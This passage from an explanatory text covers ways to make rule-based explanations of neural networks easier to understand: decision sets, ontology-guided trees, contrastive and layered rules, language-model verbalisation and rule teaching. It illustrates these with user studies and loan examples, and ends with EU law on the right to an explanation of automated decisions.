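*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment that separates the two possibilities, though its explanations were in ordinary language rather than rules. Adding an explanation raised *appropriate reliance*, which counts both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain came from people accepting right advice more often, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

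## How can a rule be made easier to understand, and at what cost?

A rule is hard to use when it is long, has hidden exceptions or relies on unfamiliar conditions. A designer can shorten the rule, choose conditions that people already know, show only the part that answers the reader's question, put the logic into ordinary language, or teach the rule with examples. Each of these changes what the reader is told, so each can make the rule a less accurate description of the network or leave out cases that matter to someone.

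### Short rules that stand alone

NeuroRule kept its rule sets short by penalising every condition. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (*Interpretable Decision Sets*, 2016) also wanted each rule to make sense alone. Their *decision set* is an unordered collection of if-then rules, so the reader doesn't have to check whether an earlier rule already applies. They learned decision sets from the true answers in the data, but the same method can copy a network if it is given the network's outputs instead.

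The program first collects combinations of conditions that hold for at least 1 per cent of the cases. It then looks for a set of rules R that does well on seven scores, which reward

- few rules;
- few conditions in total;
- little overlap between rules for the same class;
- little overlap between rules for different classes;
- at least one rule for every class;
- few cases to which a rule assigns the wrong class; and
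- many cases to which at least one rule assigns the right class.

The program tries to maximise the weighted sum

λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + … + λ₇f₇(R),

where f₁ to f₇ are the scores and the weights λ set how much accuracy to trade for brevity. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose the weights by trial on 5 per cent of the data, and accepted only sets with at most 15 rules and an average of at most 10 conditions per rule.

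Finding the best set is NP-hard. The search they use guarantees an expected score of at least about two fifths of the best possible. This guarantee is weak because they subtract each undesirable quantity from a very large constant to keep the scores from going negative, so with equal weights a decision set with no rules would get almost the full score. The search is also slow. In *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr rewrote the program to run up to several orders of magnitude faster.

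Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the results on 47 Stanford students taking a data mining course. Each student saw either a decision set or an ordered list of rules from another program, both learned from the records of about 150,000 patients with six diseases. The students described in words which patients the rules assigned to a disease and answered true/false questions about whether certain facts were enough for a diagnosis.

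| | Decision set | Ordered list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 s | 397 s |
| Correct true/false answers | 97% | 82% |
| Time per true/false answer | 28 s | 36 s |

Students often described the ordered rules as if each applied independently, leaving out the condition that no earlier rule had applied. Brevity cannot explain the difference, because in the two examples that Lakkaraju and colleagues print, the decision set has 18 conditions and the ordered list has only 10.

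Even in a decision set, the rules are not fully independent. If a patient meets one rule for lung cancer and another for diabetes, the program picks the rule that did better on the training data, so a reader who stops at a lung cancer rule that fits will sometimes be wrong. If no rule applies, the program picks the most common class. Together, these two fallbacks decided 14 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the data.

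Removing the overlap has its own price. The four rules of the loan network overlap, because an applicant with all four favourable facts meets every one of them. Rules that never overlap would approve anyone with

- a steady job, no missed payments and savings;
- a steady job, no missed payments, no savings and no large debt;
- a steady job, missed payments, savings and no large debt; or
- no steady job, no missed payments, savings and no large debt.

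This version has 15 conditions instead of 12. Worse, each of the last three rules contains an unfavourable fact, which makes it look as though the network approved some applicants partly because they had no savings.

Making rules shorter also reduces accuracy. Lakkaraju and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. On the medical data, removing the two scores that reward brevity raised the AUC from 61.2 to 63.6 per cent but lengthened the average rule from 3.2 conditions to 6.9. The loss of accuracy can also fall mainly on rare cases. Without the score for covering every class, the program produced no rule for myelofibrosis, a rare blood cancer, and the ordered list left out two of the six diseases. A bank that wanted a short rule set could likewise save the most space by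 leaving out the most unusual applicants, who may be the most likely to ask for an explanation.

### Conditions that people already know

In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) change the concepts used in the rules but keep the rules about the same length. Their program, Trepan Reloaded, copies a network with a decision tree, as TREPAN does. TREPAN chooses each test in the tree by its *gain*, a measure of how well the test separates the network's outputs. Trepan Reloaded reduces the gain of tests on specialised concepts, on the theory that people know general concepts better.

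An ontology shows how general a concept is by how many others it includes. For a concept X, Confalonieri and colleagues calculate

IC(X) = 1 − log(number of concepts that X includes) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

adjusted gain = (1 − IC(X)) × gain.

The printed part of the loan ontology has 13 concepts. Gender includes four of them: itself, male, female, and an empty concept that the logic places under every concept. Its IC is 1 − log 4 / log 13 = 0.46, so a test on gender keeps 54 per cent of its gain. A concept that includes only itself and the empty concept has an IC of 0.73, so a test on it keeps 27 per cent. The program therefore chooses gender unless the more specific test separates the outputs at least twice as well.

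Sixty-three people, recruited from students and the researchers' friends and acquaintances, used trees about loans or heart disease. They classified a case, judged whether a given fact could affect the outcome, and looked for an action that would change an outcome. The table gives the share of correct answers and the average time.

| Task | TREPAN | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 87%, 43 s | 94%, 24 s |
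| Judge whether a fact matters | 78%, 28 s | 90%, 21 s |
| Find a change that alters the outcome | 49%, 117 s | 67%, 58 s |

People were also more confident with the new trees and rated them easier to understand. The new trees were slightly simpler, but the advantage in the first two tasks remained after Confalonieri and colleagues accounted for complexity. In the third task, the gain in accuracy was clear only for loans. The experiment used only twelve trees, one from each program for each subject and size, so the results may partly reflect which tests happened to appear in them. The researchers also didn't check whether participants knew the general concepts better.

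Fidelity fell only slightly, from 92.75 to 92.64 per cent for loans and from 89.25 to 88.17 per cent for heart disease. A larger drawback, which these figures don't show, is that Trepan Reloaded sets the gain of any input without a concept in the ontology to zero and so never tests it. The loan ontology had no concept for credit history or education, so the new tree could not mention either, however much the network relied on them. Whoever writes the ontology therefore decides which reasons the explanation can contain. In the small loan tree that Confalonieri and colleagues print, gender came first. An applicant who read that tree might reasonably suspect discrimination, though gender came first partly because of its place in the ontology.

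### Only what the question requires

A refused applicant rarely needs the whole rule. The question is usually why the network refused instead of approving, and a *contrastive* rule answers it by stating only what separates the two outputs in this case. For example, one of the earlier applicants had a large debt, no job, no savings and no missed payments. A contrastive rule for this person is:

*Among applicants with no missed payments, the network approves those who meet at least two of these three conditions: a steady job, savings, and no large debt.*

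The applicant meets none of the three and can see that two things have to change. People who had to find such changes themselves were wrong a third of the time, even with the better trees of Confalonieri and colleagues, which is a good reason to work out the changes for them.

The contrastive rule is short because it assumes that the payment record won't change. If the applicant spends a year saving and paying off the debt but misses a payment, the network's total is 2 and it refuses again. A contrastive rule also depends on the alternative its author has in mind, so a reader with a different question may need a different rule. The evidence from people is mixed, since the counterfactuals in Cau and Spano's loan experiment improved decisions but seemed less understandable to participants.

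Sometimes a reader only wants to know which facts were enough to produce the output. *No silver bullet* argues that even models designed to be readable need such explanations, in the form of minimal sufficient reasons. To apply rule 3 of the ordered list for the loan network, for example, a reader has to check four facts about the applicant. Three of them are enough for approval, but the reader can discover this only by comparing rule 3 with rule 1.

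A rule set can be arranged in layers so that readers can start with an overview. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) divides the cases into regions and approximates the model in each region with a small decision set, balancing fidelity against ease of reading. A later version (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) lets users customise the explanation, for instance by choosing the facts that define the regions. Confalonieri and colleagues report that people in a user study answered more accurately and faster with this approach than with other explanation models.

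For the loan network, the outer layer could be the payment record:

- *No missed payments:* approve anyone with a job and savings, a job and no large debt, or savings and no large debt.
- *Missed payments:* approve anyone with a job, savings and no large debt.

This describes the network exactly. An officer checking one application needs to read only one of the two lines. But an officer who only ever reads the first line will not notice how much stricter the network is with people who have missed a payment. An auditor looking for unfair treatment needs that comparison, and might find it faster if the lines were arranged differently.

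### Rules in ordinary language

A language model can turn a logical rule into a sentence in seconds. *Rule2Text* (2025) tested this on rules that the program AMIE had extracted from knowledge graphs, which are databases of linked facts. The rules therefore describe data, not a neural network. A typical rule is "if x was born in y, and y is in z, then x is a citizen of z". Three language models put such rules into words, and people rated the results for accuracy and clarity. The models did best when they reasoned step by step and were told what type of thing each variable stood for, such as a person, city or country. The ratings were encouraging overall, but complex rules remained difficult.

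In a longer paper from the following month, also called *Rule2Text* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the best explanations. The researchers also had a language model judge explanations. Its judgments agreed fairly well with those of the human raters, and it helped to build a collection of reference explanations. Training a model on references raised its ROUGE score from 0.02 to 0.78 in one specialised field. ROUGE measures how much wording two texts share, so it is a poor check on logic. A sentence that replaced "and" with "or" could describe a different rule and still score almost as well as the correct one.

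Ordinary English also doesn't use brackets to show which conditions belong together. "The network approves applicants with savings or a steady job and no missed payments" could mean that everyone needs a clean payment record, or that only those without savings do. A formal rule has to specify which is meant, but an English sentence can be ambiguous without anyone noticing.

Any errors in putting a rule into words add to the errors in the rule itself. If a rule matches the network on 95 per cent of cases, and the sentence matches the rule on 95 per cent, the sentence may match the network on as few as 90 per cent. A researcher could measure the errors in the wording by asking new readers to predict outputs from the sentence alone, then comparing their answers with the formal rule's. Ratings of clarity cannot replace this test. In the experiment by Siu and colleagues, participants preferred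 specifications in English to the symbols, but were not significantly better at checking the English versions.

### Teaching the rule

People usually learn a skill from examples and practice as well as from rules. The computer scientist Donald Michie proposed judging a learning program by whether people perform a task better after studying what it has learned. Muggleton and colleagues put this standard to the test in 2018 and found that people classified new examples more accurately after they had seen a machine-learned logical rule. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then asked whether such a rule could also make people worse. They define

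explanatory effect = accuracy after examples and an explanation − accuracy after examples alone,

so a harmful explanation is one with a negative effect.

They taught a board game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different appearance, so that participants could not rely on experience. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three of the player's own moves. The rules use the idea of a *pair*, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty:

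- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you exactly two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that after your opponent blocks it you can win in two.

Everyone learned what a pair was, was tested on choosing moves in 15 positions, practised on 9 more with the correct answers shown, and then took another test of 15. During practice, half of the participants also saw the rules in words and pictures, applied to the position in front of them. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people recruited online, all with middling scores on the first test.

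The rules improved performance on two-move wins (p = .028) and made no clear difference to one-move wins. On three-move wins, the group that saw the rules got worse (p = .005), even though the three-move rule was correct, and did worse than people who had only practised with the answers.

Ai and colleagues explain these results by a *cognitive window* with two limits. One is the size of the search that a learner faces. With m patterns that a clause of the rule can follow, p basic concepts and at most j conditions per clause, the number of possible rules with n clauses is

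mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

In the game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2. That gives 1,024 possible rules with two clauses and about a million with four. The full three-move strategy has seven clauses, and there are about 34 billion possible rules of that length. The other limit is the effort of using the rule, which Ai and colleagues estimate by counting the symbols a person has to handle at each step. A rule helps only if using it takes less effort than working out the move without it. The one-move rule saves no effort, because a beginner would look for a winning line anyway.

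The window fits the results, but Ai and colleagues derived it partly from those results. They inferred how many clauses people can manage, two for the online participants and four for students, from strategies that participants wrote down in the same experiments. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect, and a trial with students ended with only seven people in one group and two in the other. The evidence that a correct rule can do harm is stronger than the evidence for the exact limits.

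People also still found it much harder to state a rule than to use it. Thirty other online participants described their strategies for particular moves. For two-move wins, only 2 of the 37 descriptions from people who had seen the rules were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. None of the descriptions for three-move wins were of high quality. A bank that tested its staff by asking them to recite a rule could therefore underestimate what they had learned.

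Ai and colleagues suggest teaching complex rules in smaller steps, each with its own practice. This might suit loan officers, who will use the same rule for years, but it takes too much time for an applicant who will read an explanation once.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it provided even suggested that her credit was very good.

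An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought that CK should receive, among other things, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. The explanation has to let people understand which of their data the system used and how, so that they can contest the decision. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from providing this explanation.

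By this standard, the digit network's 79,400 weights would not count as an explanation, even if they meet Hempel's conditions. Neither would an exact tree with eleven weighted sums per rule. The Court also required the explanation to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a rule from the bank's handbook that supports the refusal but was not used to reach it would fail. The Court did not say how faithful an approximate rule has to be, or how to test whether the person has understood it.

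It did suggest that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This amounts to a contrastive rule, which is short and useful for contesting a decision. But the rule has to be correct, and LORE's counterfactual rules often were not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs both sides' interests.

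Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right for people significantly affected by a decision based on certain high-risk AI systems. They can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right covers decisions in which a human took part, and the organisation that uses the system, not the developer, owes the explanation. The right applies to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, except for safety components of critical infrastructure.

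In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the Act's timetable. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, applies the Act in general from 2 August 2026 but postpones several parts. Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is not postponed, so it has applied since that date. The postponed parts include the rules that classify systems as high-risk and those that oblige developers to give users the information needed for an explanation. For the systems in Annex III, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, it is uncertain whether an applicant can enforce the right, and a bank that tries to comply may have to explain a system whose developer is not yet obliged to give it the necessary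 information.
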